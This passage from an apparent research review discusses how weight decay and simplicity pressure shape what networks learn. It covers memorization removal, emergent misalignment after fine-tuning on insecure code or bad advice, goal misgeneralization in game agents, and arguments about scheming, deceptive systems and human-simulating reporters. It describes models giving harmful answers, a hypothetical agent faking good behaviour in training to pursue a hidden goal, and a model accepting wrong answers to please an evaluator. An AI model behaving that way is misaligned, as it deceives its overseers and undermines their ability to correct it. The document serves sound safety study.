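Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used the same difference to remove memorized text from OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. A memorized passage depends on weight directions that few other passages use, so the curvature in those directions is low when averaged over many texts. They estimated the average curvature in three layers and deleted the flattest directions. Before the edit, the model completed 99.9% of a set of memorized training passages exactly, and afterward only 3.4%. Other abilities declined by very different amounts:

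| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The edit hurt recall of rare facts most. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on company CEOs, one of the rarest relations, fell by 78%. In one arithmetic problem, the edited model produced the same reasoning as before but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized such sums or needs unusually precise weights to calculate them. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on other text from 19.0 to 22.8.

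The same kind of edit improved an image network trained with random labels on 10% of its images. The network stopped reproducing most of the random labels, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Removing memorized content helped here because the content was noise, whereas removing factual knowledge hurt. In similar image networks, stronger weight decay during training generally separated memorized content from general content more sharply. Merullo and colleagues did not vary weight decay in language models, so their edit shows which abilities are at risk but not how much of them ordinary decay removes.

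Decay also gradually erases what a model learned early in training. Each step multiplies the contribution of every earlier update by 1 − αλ, where α is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. With α = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, half of an update remains after about 23,000 steps. Later text reinforces common patterns, but not a fact that appears only once. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) uses such calculations to infer that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the examples from the first 40% of its training, and that Llama 3 405B has probably forgotten those from the first 10%. These are rough estimates, because testing them directly on models that large would have been too expensive.

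### Exceptions within the intended rule

Some intended objectives contain real exceptions. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) gives the example of chess, where a player should normally protect the queen but should sacrifice it to play Légal's mate. A network that learns only the general rule has learned a simpler objective than the designers intended.

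*To grok or not to grok* (2023) shows how weight decay can make a network ignore exceptions in its training data. Networks were trained on modular arithmetic examples, some of which had wrong answers. Without regularization, large enough networks learned the rule and memorized the wrong answers. With weight decay, they could give the correct answer even on the training examples with wrong answers. This is useful if the unusual answers are mistakes, but if the designers had included them deliberately, the network would have failed to learn part of the objective.

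Exceptions can also follow a rule of their own. Suppose an assistant should carry out all requests except one dangerous kind, and describing this exception takes 500 bits. If a network without the exception gives the right response to such a request a probability of 0.01, encoding that response takes 6.6 bits. Adding the exception then shortens the total description only if the training data contains more than about 75 such requests. Tripling the weight on model bits raises this threshold to about 225. The harm a wrong response would do doesn't affect either threshold, because the loss depends only on how often the case appears and how badly the network predicts it.

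The damage may extend beyond the rare cases. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

### Repeating rare cases or supplying them in the input

Designers can make a rare case count for more by repeating it or giving it a larger weight in the loss. In the L2 formula, ten copies of an example multiply q by about ten, so a weight that only 0.01% of the examples need keeps half its size instead of 9%. Reweighting should help most, as it did on Waterbirds and CelebA, when the penalty is so strong that the network can't fit every example.

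Small experiments support making exceptions more common in the training data. In *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026), networks learned a rule based on a sine curve, with some exceptions. When the exceptions made up 2.5% of the data, predictions for them first moved toward the right values, then fell back toward the rule and recovered only later. When they made up 40%, this reversal almost disappeared. When exceptions are rare, stopping training at the wrong time can therefore leave a network that applies the rule to everything.

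Language models may need to see a fact at a minimum frequency to learn it. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes such a threshold, which depends on the size of the model. But no fixed number of copies is enough for every passage. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) found that training on other data counteracts the memorization of duplicated passages and causes forgetting, which explains why these passages need so many copies.

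Copying an example also strengthens any mistake in it. A second, independent example is better evidence that a case matters. In the case with 1,000 training examples, about 92 uncommon subpopulations appear exactly twice, compared with an average of only 0.25 very rare ones. A copy doesn't add this evidence, so designers have to check that an unusual example is correct before they repeat it.

Designers can also supply rare information in the input instead of relying on the weights. On a set of trivia questions, the edit by Merullo and colleagues lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model answered from memory. When the model received the relevant Wikipedia page, accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 72.0%. Simplicity pressure might similarly do less harm to exceptions that designers write into a model's instructions, although this only works for exceptions they have thought of.

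## Do language models adopt broad misbehavior because it is the lower-norm solution?

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task sometimes changes its behavior far more than developers intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code on new coding tasks more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with none before the training. In some, it gave illegal advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of harmful answers was about 50%.

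Fine-tuning a model on harmful answers in one domain can make it misbehave in many others, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. It doesn't happen in every model. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became broadly misaligned in both of their runs. Those two had more than 200 billion parameters each. But Betley and colleagues report that other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical, financial and sports advice in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

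### Two solutions to the same medical data

Suppose the training data consists only of bad answers to medical questions. A model can fit this data by giving bad advice about medicine and behaving normally otherwise, or by giving bad advice about everything. No training example distinguishes the two, so which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) produced both broad and narrow misalignment in the same chat model and compared them. After ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, the model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

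The narrow solution was hard to obtain. Mixing in good advice from other fields did not produce it. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and by the time the general misbehavior had disappeared, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Soligo and colleagues succeeded only by penalizing changes in behavior outside medicine:

L_medical(θ) + γ · D_other(θ)

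Here D_other is the KL divergence between the output probabilities of the original and the fine-tuned model on advice from other fields, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. With a large γ, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller γ, some models only appeared narrow. They became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the trained weights, so they had learned the general solution too weakly to notice.

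Training for many epochs on a handful of examples also produced a narrow model, though it gave bad medical advice much less often. This worked with up to about four examples for the smallest trainable change to the weights that was tested, and up to 15 to 25 for a larger one. This limit resembles the critical dataset size in modular addition, below which memorizing takes less weight norm than learning a rule.

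### Efficiency, stability and reversion

The norm in these experiments measures the change to the model, not the model's full set of weights. Soligo and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds B·A to it. Training adjusts only the thin matrices B and A, whose width limits the rank of the change. They also trained steering vectors, which are lists of numbers added to the activity of one layer. In both cases the change starts at zero, so a solution with a lower norm is closer to the original chat model.

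To measure efficiency, the researchers multiplied each finished change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to reach its lowest loss, and that loss was still higher than the general solution's. This measurement applies the idea of circuit efficiency from the grokking experiments to a change in a large model.

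The difference in loss is less surprising than the difference in norm. The general solution was trained to minimize only the medical loss, while the narrow one was trained to minimize the medical loss plus a penalty, so the narrow one could reach the same medical loss only if the penalty didn't interfere with minimizing it. The penalty did not act directly on the norm, so the narrow solution's larger norm is better evidence than its higher loss that narrow misbehavior is harder to express.

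For the stability test, Soligo and colleagues replaced part of each trained matrix or vector x with noise y perpendicular to it:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

As the noise level ε increased, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution than for the general solution, both for steering vectors and for LoRA changes of rank 1 and rank 32. In Hinton and van Camp's code, weights take fewer bits to describe when they are smaller or tolerate more noise, so the general solution would probably have the shorter description too.

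Finally, they took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data. The models reverted to the general solution, so the narrow solution is not stable under ordinary training, at least in this setup.

### Why would the narrow rule cost more?

Soligo and colleagues suggested that a narrow model needs an internal gate that switches the bad advice on "if medical", and that an imperfect gate is expensive under cross-entropy. Some made-up numbers show how. Suppose the general model always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. The narrow model gives it 0.55 when the gate works, which is 95% of the time, and 0.001 when the gate fails. Its average loss is

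0.95 · 0.60 + 0.05 · 6.91 ≈ 0.91

The narrow model gives the bad answer a higher probability on average, but its rare failures outweigh this advantage in the loss.

It isn't obvious that the gate should fail so often. Language models recognize medical questions very well, and a gate that switched on whenever there was any doubt would avoid the large losses without making the model praise dictators. Soligo and colleagues offered the idea as an untested possibility. A simpler explanation is that the narrow rule consists of the general rule plus a condition, which the model also has to learn.

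The origin of the data could also matter. Another language model wrote the bad advice after receiving a short instruction to be subtly misaligned, so the easiest way to imitate its answers may be to adopt that instruction everywhere. But this can't be the whole explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry answers that people had written for a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers produced broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, to a lesser degree, which suggests that some of the effect comes from fine-tuning in general.

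### Would changing the weight decay help?

If the general solution has both a lower loss and a lower norm than the narrow one, weight decay is not needed to explain why models learn it. The general solution then has a lower penalized loss at every penalty strength, including zero. Weakening the penalty should not make models learn the narrow solution instead, and strengthening it should only widen the gap in penalized loss.

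The norm could still matter without weight decay, because gradient descent starts from the original chat model and tends to find low-loss solutions that change its weights only slightly.

Soligo and colleagues measured norms but did not vary weight decay to see whether the preferred solution changed. The only direct test is a control experiment by Betley and colleagues, who investigated whether emergent misalignment is a form of grokking. When they lowered weight decay from 0.01 to 0 while training on insecure code, the probability of misaligned answers changed over training in the same way. When they trained beyond one epoch, the probability leveled off without the sudden jump seen in grokking.

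This is a weak test, because a decay of 0.01 has almost no effect in such a short run. Zhang and colleagues, who based their settings on that work, used learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003 for about 300 steps. At those values, decay shrinks the trained weights by less than 0.01% in total. It would be more informative to raise the decay at least a thousandfold and check whether broad and narrow misbehavior decline together.

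Limiting the rank of a LoRA change is another way to restrict what fine-tuning can learn. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025), researchers at the AI safety organization FAR.AI proposed that a tight limit forces the model to strengthen a general trait it already has, because it can't build features specific to the task. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512. As they had predicted, misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked around rank 50 and then fell. But the average rate was only about 2%, most of it came from two questions, and the runs above rank 192 also used lower-precision weights. The result is at best weak evidence that more capacity allows a narrower solution.

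Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to lead to a narrow solution either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with 29 schedules. On their sets of 200 and 320 questions, no run beat another by more than about 4 points out of 100 on alignment while also reaching a lower training loss. On a set of 24 questions from earlier work, the largest such difference was 17 points, which they attribute to the small number of questions. But every run answered the same questions 100 times each, so chance in the sampled answers is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

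Stopping early is more promising, although the evidence conflicts. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that, on average, the models had learned 93% of the insecure coding task before they became measurably more misaligned than models trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping can work, because their 32-billion-parameter model kept improving at the coding task after misalignment began to rise.

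A model that passes the test may also have learned the general solution at low strength, like the models Soligo and colleagues trained with a small γ. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training Qwen3-235B early, but it still behaved much like the fully trained version under adversarial prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1, the other of their two most susceptible models, did no worse than a model trained on secure code.

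### Small changes in weights, large changes in behavior

The general solution changes the model's behavior more than the narrow one does, even though it changes the weights less. Soligo and colleagues found that its KL divergence from the original model was about twice that of the narrow solution. They had trained the narrow model with a penalty on divergence outside medicine, but the difference was about as large on medical questions, where the penalty didn't apply.

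A penalty on the weight norm and a penalty on changed behavior therefore rank the two solutions in opposite order. Weight decay on the LoRA matrices favors broad misbehavior, even though it pulls the model back toward the original chat model, because broad misbehavior requires the smaller change in weights.

Penalizing behavior has drawbacks that depend on where the penalty applies. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) penalized KL divergence on the fine-tuning examples themselves. This prevented broad misalignment, but it also kept the model from learning the narrow behavior and interfered with a harmless arithmetic task that required unusual answers. Their best method added ordinary examples of good answers, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than aligned ones do. These examples raise the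 loss of the general solution, so it no longer fits the training data as well as the narrow one.

### How general is the general solution?

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) object to describing the effect as a switch to a general evil character. They used the internal activity of six models, recorded before fine-tuning, to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the models misbehaved less on more distant prompts. The rank correlation between distance and misbehavior averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. These figures use the best layer and average over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the relationship is weaker for single prompts.

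The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The internal directions associated with misalignment were similar for medical and financial advice but almost perpendicular for medical advice and insecure code. Removing a medical-advice model's own misalignment direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

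These results are consistent with the finding that the broader solution has a lower norm. But they show that solutions vary in how general they are and that different datasets lead to different broad solutions, so the norms measured for medical advice may not apply to insecure code.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) combined three topics (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization) and fine-tuned a model on each combination. Misbehavior spread easily between topics but less easily between tasks. Models apparently ignore a condition such as "if the topic is medical" more readily than one such as "if the user wants a critique". A theory based on norms would have to explain why the second condition adds less to the weight norm.

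### What pretraining makes cheap

In modular addition, a preference for efficient solutions leads a network to replace a lookup table with the intended rule. The same kind of preference leads a language model fine-tuned on bad medical advice to give bad advice on other subjects too, which its designers don't want. The two networks also start from different places. The one that learns addition starts from random weights, whereas the language model has already learned from human text to represent many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones. If pretraining has left a compact way to represent a harmful adviser, fine-tuning only has to strengthen it, and restricting the bad advice to medicine takes additional changes.

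Soligo and colleagues found some evidence for this. The general direction has more influence in the pretraining distribution than the narrow one, though they do not know why pretraining produces such an efficient representation of misalignment. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained, so safety training is not the source, or at least not the only one.

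Varying a large model's pretraining data is hard, so Askin and colleagues used a small model and artificial tasks. Each task had two acceptable answers, such as the first or the last step in a sequence, and they arbitrarily labeled one of them "misaligned". They pretrained the model on a mixture of both answers, trained it to give the other answer in every domain, and then fine-tuned it on the "misaligned" answer in a single domain.

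On the hardest task, raising the share of second answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100% increased their spread to other domains from about 7% to 15%. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18%. Pretraining data can therefore affect how far a later change spreads, at least for a task the model hasn't learned well. Askin and colleagues did not measure norms, so the experiment doesn't show that the norm of the broader change had shrunk.

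The same tendency can help when the training examples are good. In experiments with ordinary language models, fine-tuning a misaligned model on good answers from almost any one combination of topic and task brought misbehavior close to zero across all the topics and tasks.

However, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that such recoveries can depend on superficial features of the data. When they alternated training on risky and safe financial advice, the model at first recovered after only 40 safe examples and then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They did not test the norm comparison, and neither they nor Askin and colleagues compared a narrow and a general version of the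 good behavior, so it remains unknown whether good conduct can generalize with as small a norm as bad conduct.

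## Would stronger simplicity pressure give a trained system the intended goal?

A system that pursues goals can do more damage with the wrong rule than an image classifier, because it may use all its skill to pursue the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it searches possible plans for the ones that score best on its own objective. Training selects the model for its behavior, so designers can't write that objective in directly.

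Simplicity pressure may make a trained system more likely to run a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model that has to output the path through a single long maze. A general procedure for searching mazes takes far fewer bits to describe than a list of every turn. A strong enough description-length penalty could select a procedure that solves all mazes, even though training contained only one. This depends on the architecture, because a network without loops needs separate weights for each round of the search.

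### Why the simplest goal is probably a proxy

A great many goals match the intended one on the training data but differ from it elsewhere, so some of them are likely to be simpler than the intended goal. Hubinger and colleagues expect that in most cases several of these proxy goals will be simpler.

They use human evolution as an illustration. People care about food and pain, which are simple to specify because people sense them directly. To care about spreading their genes, early humans would have needed an inborn model of DNA, since they couldn't learn about it from anything they observed. The example is limited because people also care about status, which takes a complicated model of other people to recognize. A complex goal can evidently emerge if it is useful enough, but the added complexity doesn't necessarily bring it closer to the intended goal.

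In discussions of the paper, one reader argued that more data should eventually produce a system with the intended goal, provided that training always selects the simplest system that fits and the data gradually expands to cover everything the designers care about. A preference for fast systems has no such tendency, since the fastest system that fits may be a lookup table. The reply was that training tests a goal in only finitely many situations. The intended goal would have to be the simplest goal that fits them, which seems unlikely even for very large datasets, although the learned goal might come close to it.

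Hubinger and colleagues add that ruling out every shorter rival gets exponentially harder as the intended goal gets more complex. The number of rivals does grow exponentially, since there can be almost 2ᵏ goals shorter than k bits. But if every rival leads to a penalized mistake in at least a share ε of situations, the error bound for short rules implies that the number of random situations needed to rule them all out grows only in proportion to k. For a 1,000-bit goal and ε = 1%, about 70,000 situations are enough for 95% confidence. If a rival may lead to a mistake in only one situation in a million, the number rises to about 700 million, and no amount of data can rule out a rival that never leads to one in training. Rivals that rarely or never lead to a mistake during training are therefore a bigger obstacle than the number of rivals.

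Making models larger doesn't remove the problem either. In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), Hubinger points out that once a model is large enough to fit all its training data, making it even larger can improve its accuracy on new examples. The smaller model already fit the data, so the improvement must come from the preference among solutions that fit. Readers replied that a larger dataset does weaken this preference if the model stays the same size.

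### What agents learn in games

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the problem in simple video games, using reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for results. In CoinRun, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its abilities but uses them for the wrong goal.

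Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Exceptions helped less in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. At first the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and the researchers then let its position vary within a region around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. It may be harder to train an agent out of a proxy that is nearly right in every level than one that is completely wrong in a few.

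It isn't clear that the agents learned these proxies for their simplicity. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key, although half were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn partly because agents come across keys more often than they open chests.

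The agents' goals were also less tidy than the theory assumes. An agent rewarded for reaching a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials, as if its goal were "yellow". *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* repeated the training with 100 random seeds. Most of the agents again preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many of them preferred a green line to the yellow gem. In CoinRun, one trained system contained two different proxies. The part that estimates future reward gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, while the part that chooses moves went right. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went through it every time.

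The order of training matters too. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach one colored shape in a maze and then, in most cases, a second one. They tested the agents on pairs of objects that had never appeared together in training. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. But preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. Agents with identical second stages could therefore end up with different goals, which would not happen if training always found the simplest goal that fits the latest data.

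These experiments varied the training levels, the order of tasks or the random seed. A search found no experiments that vary weight decay in CoinRun or similar environments, so predictions about how stronger decay would affect an agent's goal rest on theory. If the coin is always at the right, decay does not push the agent to learn about coins. If 2% of levels are exceptions, the weights that track the coin are useful only in those levels. By the earlier L2 formula for rarely used weights, with a curvature of 1, they keep 95% of their size at a decay coefficient of 0.001 but only half at 0.02. Strong decay could therefore undo the benefit of the exceptions, and an experiment could test this directly.

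Another way to change the learned goal is to give more weight to levels where the intended goal and a proxy conflict. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) replaces average reward with worst-case regret as the training objective. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than the best possible agent would. The paper proves that an agent pursuing a proxy can come close to the highest average reward but not to the lowest worst-case regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods misgeneralized less than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the best solution. As with group DRO, this can only work if training can include situations where the goals conflict.

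### Which part of the system has to be simple?

A more capable system might understand that training can change it, and so behave well only to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls such a system a schemer and examines whether simplicity pressure favors it. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training could select the simplest of them, whereas a system that values good behavior for its own sake needs a more specific goal.

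The answer depends partly on what "simple" means. It can refer to the length of a program that does the same thing as the network, or to the number of parameters the network uses to do it. Carlsmith usually prefers the second measure, because parameters that one mechanism doesn't need can be used elsewhere to raise the reward. Some people also call a hypothesis simple merely because it has a high prior probability. By that definition, the claim that training favors schemers because they are simple is circular.

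The answer also depends on whether we measure the complexity of the goal or of the whole system. People often add up the complexity of a system's knowledge, planning method and goal, and assume that only the goal differs between systems. Carlsmith doubts this assumption because a schemer also has to work out how to earn reward and when to stop cooperating. If that reasoning takes additional parameters, a schemer could be more complex overall even if its goal is simpler.

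The saving from a simpler goal may also be tiny. Carlsmith supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or one millionth of the model. Because a schemer still needs to understand honesty to fake it, it saves less than that.

Once a system has a concept, its goal can be a pointer to that concept, roughly "pursue that". A goal that points to a complicated concept may then take no more bits to specify than one that points to a simple concept. Even if some concepts are harder to point to, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion. At one parameter per bit, the simplest scheming goal would need at most about 50 fewer parameters than the intended goal, in a model with a trillion parameters.

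Whether 50 bits matter depends on how training selects a system. When two systems fit the data equally well, an exact description-length penalty always selects the shorter one, even if it is shorter by only one bit. An ideal learner that gives a program of length K a weight of 2⁻ᴷ would consider the shorter system 2⁵⁰ times as likely. Gradient descent is far less precise, and the games suggest that the order of training can outweigh much larger differences. Even for the ideal learner, 51 extra bits of reasoning about when to defect would cancel the advantage.

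A pointer can also shorten the description of an honest system. Hubinger and colleagues call a system corrigibly aligned if its goal points to its own model of the training objective. Such a system can look up details of the objective in its environment instead of having the full objective built in. But a deceptive system can save bits in the same way, so a description-length penalty doesn't clearly separate the two. A penalty on computing time might separate them, since the deceptive system also has to look for chances to defect, but it would also favor easily computed proxies.

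Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have simpler goals than other systems, but the difference may be very small. If selection for simplicity were very strong and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, even training on a game about gold coins should produce a system with that goal. Carlsmith is skeptical of this, and in the game experiments the agents' proxies were all closely related to their training.

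There is also less reason to trust simplicity for goals than for predictions. A preference for simple hypotheses can improve predictions because many patterns in the world are simple, but no similar fact makes the simplest goal the one designers want.

### Can we infer a system's goal by counting?

Many arguments that AI systems will scheme rely on the number of possible goals rather than their simplicity. According to these arguments, more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good behavior, so without other information we should expect a schemer. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning implies that neural networks never generalize.

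Belrose and Pope use the example of adding four-digit numbers, which has 100 million possible problems. Almost all functions that fit a training set of 992 problems are wrong nearly everywhere else, yet real networks learn to add. Belrose and Pope blame the mistaken expectation that networks would fail on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability unless we have a reason to favor some.

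Defenders of the counting argument, including Hubinger, answer that we should count programs or weight settings instead of functions. A simple function leaves many bits of a program free, so far more programs compute it than compute a memorizing function, which uses up most of the bits. The argument then implies that networks will generalize, but it can still imply an unintended goal if many simple goals lead to good behavior in training. This reply defends the argument by adding a preference for simplicity, so we still need to know which goals are simple for a neural network.

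*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses an old puzzle to show how much a probability depends on what we count. We draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, and ask whether it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The probability is 1/3 if we pick the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick the chord's midpoint at random. A commenter objected that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any reasonable space of goals. The author replied that most possible DNA sequences for an animal as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce no legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. A target's share of the possibilities therefore tells us little about whether a process that selects for it will reach it.

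CoinRun is also evidence against predicting a system's goal by simply counting the goals that fit its training data. Countless strange goals fit a training set in which 2% of the coins are in random places, but the agents mostly learned to go for the coin. This is weaker evidence about schemers, because nothing suggests that these small agents understood their training. A system that understood its training could behave well with almost any goal, so no example of good behavior would rule that goal out.

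Belrose and Pope also reject the argument from simplicity. They say the same logic implies that a network should memorize its training examples and output a constant everywhere else, because a constant is simple. This comparison is weak because the network would still have to store a long list of examples. A better argument is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it detects a subtle sign that it can misbehave without being caught. But weight decay penalizes steep changes only weakly in deep networks, so it might do little to prevent such sharp changes in behavior.

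Their most basic objection is to the idea that a system's goal is a separate component that the rest of the system serves. They see goals as descriptions of patterns in behavior. If they are right, no single part of the network contains a goal that a penalty could shorten.

### Could weight decay change a goal later in training?

Suppose a network does have such a component. Weight decay continues throughout training, so it might change the goal after the system has learned to behave well. People have used this possibility to argue for both alarming and reassuring conclusions.

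The alarming version starts with a system that has the intended goal. If a simpler proxy leads to the same behavior in training, decay could gradually replace the goal with the proxy, much as it replaces a lookup table with a rule in modular addition. This assumes that:

- the proxy earns the same reward in training, or differs so rarely that the loss hardly matters;
- the proxy needs a smaller weight norm, which a shorter definition in words doesn't guarantee;
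- small changes to the weights can lead from one goal to the other without raising the loss much on the way.

The circuit-efficiency theory of grokking makes drift from the goal to the proxy plausible when these conditions hold. In ungrokking, a network does lose an intended rule that still fits its data, but this happened because researchers shrank the training set. Regular training on situations where the goal and the proxy conflict should counteract the drift.

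The argument that stronger simplicity pressure would help starts with a deceptive system. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate deception with an agent whose goal is to reach corner B of a small grid, while training rewards reaching corner A. The agent plays two rounds during training and three afterward. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it keeps its goal and can reach B three times.

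Once a system is fully deceptive, training puts little pressure on its hidden goal, because the system behaves the same way whatever the goal is. Hubinger and colleagues expect the goal to stay fixed, apart from random drift and the effects of penalties on computing time or description length. The reassuring argument relies on these exceptions. A deceptive system has to reason from its hidden goal to the conclusion that it should behave well, while a system that simply aims to behave well doesn't need that step. Weight decay might therefore remove the hidden goal, since the network could then behave the same way with smaller weights.

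The hidden goal is not an unused weight, however. It motivates the good behavior, so shrinking it would make the behavior worse, and the loss gradient would push it back. Decay can remove it only if another mechanism takes over its job. The argument therefore assumes that:

- the network has, or can gradually build, a direct drive to behave well;
- this drive produces the same behavior with a smaller weight norm than the hidden goal and the reasoning that follows from it;
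- no other hidden goal is cheaper still;
- the system can't protect its goal by influencing how training changes it.

The third assumption is doubtful. A system with the goal of making paperclips might drift toward making staples, if that goal takes less weight to represent, and remain just as deceptive. A direct drive to earn reward needs at least a pointer to the reward, which might take more weight to represent than a very simple hidden goal. Even if simplicity pressure favors that drive, the system would pursue what training rewards, which matches what the designers want only if their feedback is accurate.

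Drift could also weaken the motive for scheming. Carlsmith points out that a system has less reason to protect its goal by behaving well if it expects training to erode the goal anyway. Both versions of the argument depend on weight decay changing what a network computes. In ordinary language-model pretraining, weight decay affects the loss mainly through the effective learning rate, so the usual settings would not obviously produce either kind of drift.

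### Learning to report what a human would believe

Inaccurate feedback creates a problem even for a system that only answers questions. Suppose an AI system monitoring a warehouse has detected that a smoke detector has failed. If someone asks whether there is a fire, the system could answer from its own information or predict what a person looking at the silent detector would believe. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) traces this distinction to a 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues on eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report the information it holds internally). The 2021 report calls the first kind of system a direct translator and the second a human simulator.

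A translator and a simulator of human judgment give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, and it isn't obvious which is simpler. The translator has to connect the system's internal knowledge to ordinary language, while the simulator needs a model of human judgment, which a language model may already have learned from text. If both need only a pointer to something the system already represents, they could be close in length, and either could be shorter.

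Mistakes in the training answers then favor the simulator, because it predicts them and the translator does not. Like the shortcut in the earlier calculation, the translator needs a list of every exception. If the simulator takes more bits to describe, its total is shorter only once the dataset contains enough mistakes. Stronger simplicity pressure raises that number, so it helps until the dataset grows large enough to contain that many. If the simulator is simpler, stronger pressure favors it from the start. In both cases, more data of the same quality favors the simulator, while correcting the wrong answers removes the advantage it gets from predicting them.

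This argument assumes that people make predictable mistakes. Random mistakes have no short description, so the simplest fit ignores them. Harris and colleagues describe a more ambitious hope based on this idea, that human feedback might be so close to human values that the simplest way to fit it is to adopt the intended behavior and treat the errors as noise. They cite experiments in which strong models trained on a weaker model's answers corrected some of its mistakes. But the strong models also copied some, which Harris and colleagues expect especially when a simple bad habit, such as agreeing with the user, explains much of the feedback.

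Their own arithmetic experiment shows how such a habit can persist. A language model had to judge whether a user's answer to an addition problem was correct, and it was often rewarded for accepting wrong answers. This reward ranged from half to one and a half times the reward for rejecting them. After ordinary training, the model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers (its false-positive rate), almost the same as the 47.4% before training. The simplest response to this feedback was apparently to keep the habit.

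Harris and colleagues then told the model in each training prompt how easily the evaluator could be swayed. In the test, they described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, which no training prompt had done. The false-positive rate fell to 21.6% on average, although the behavior persisted in three of the nine runs. The added description let the model attribute the flawed rewards to the evaluator. A stronger simplicity penalty alone could not have made that possible.
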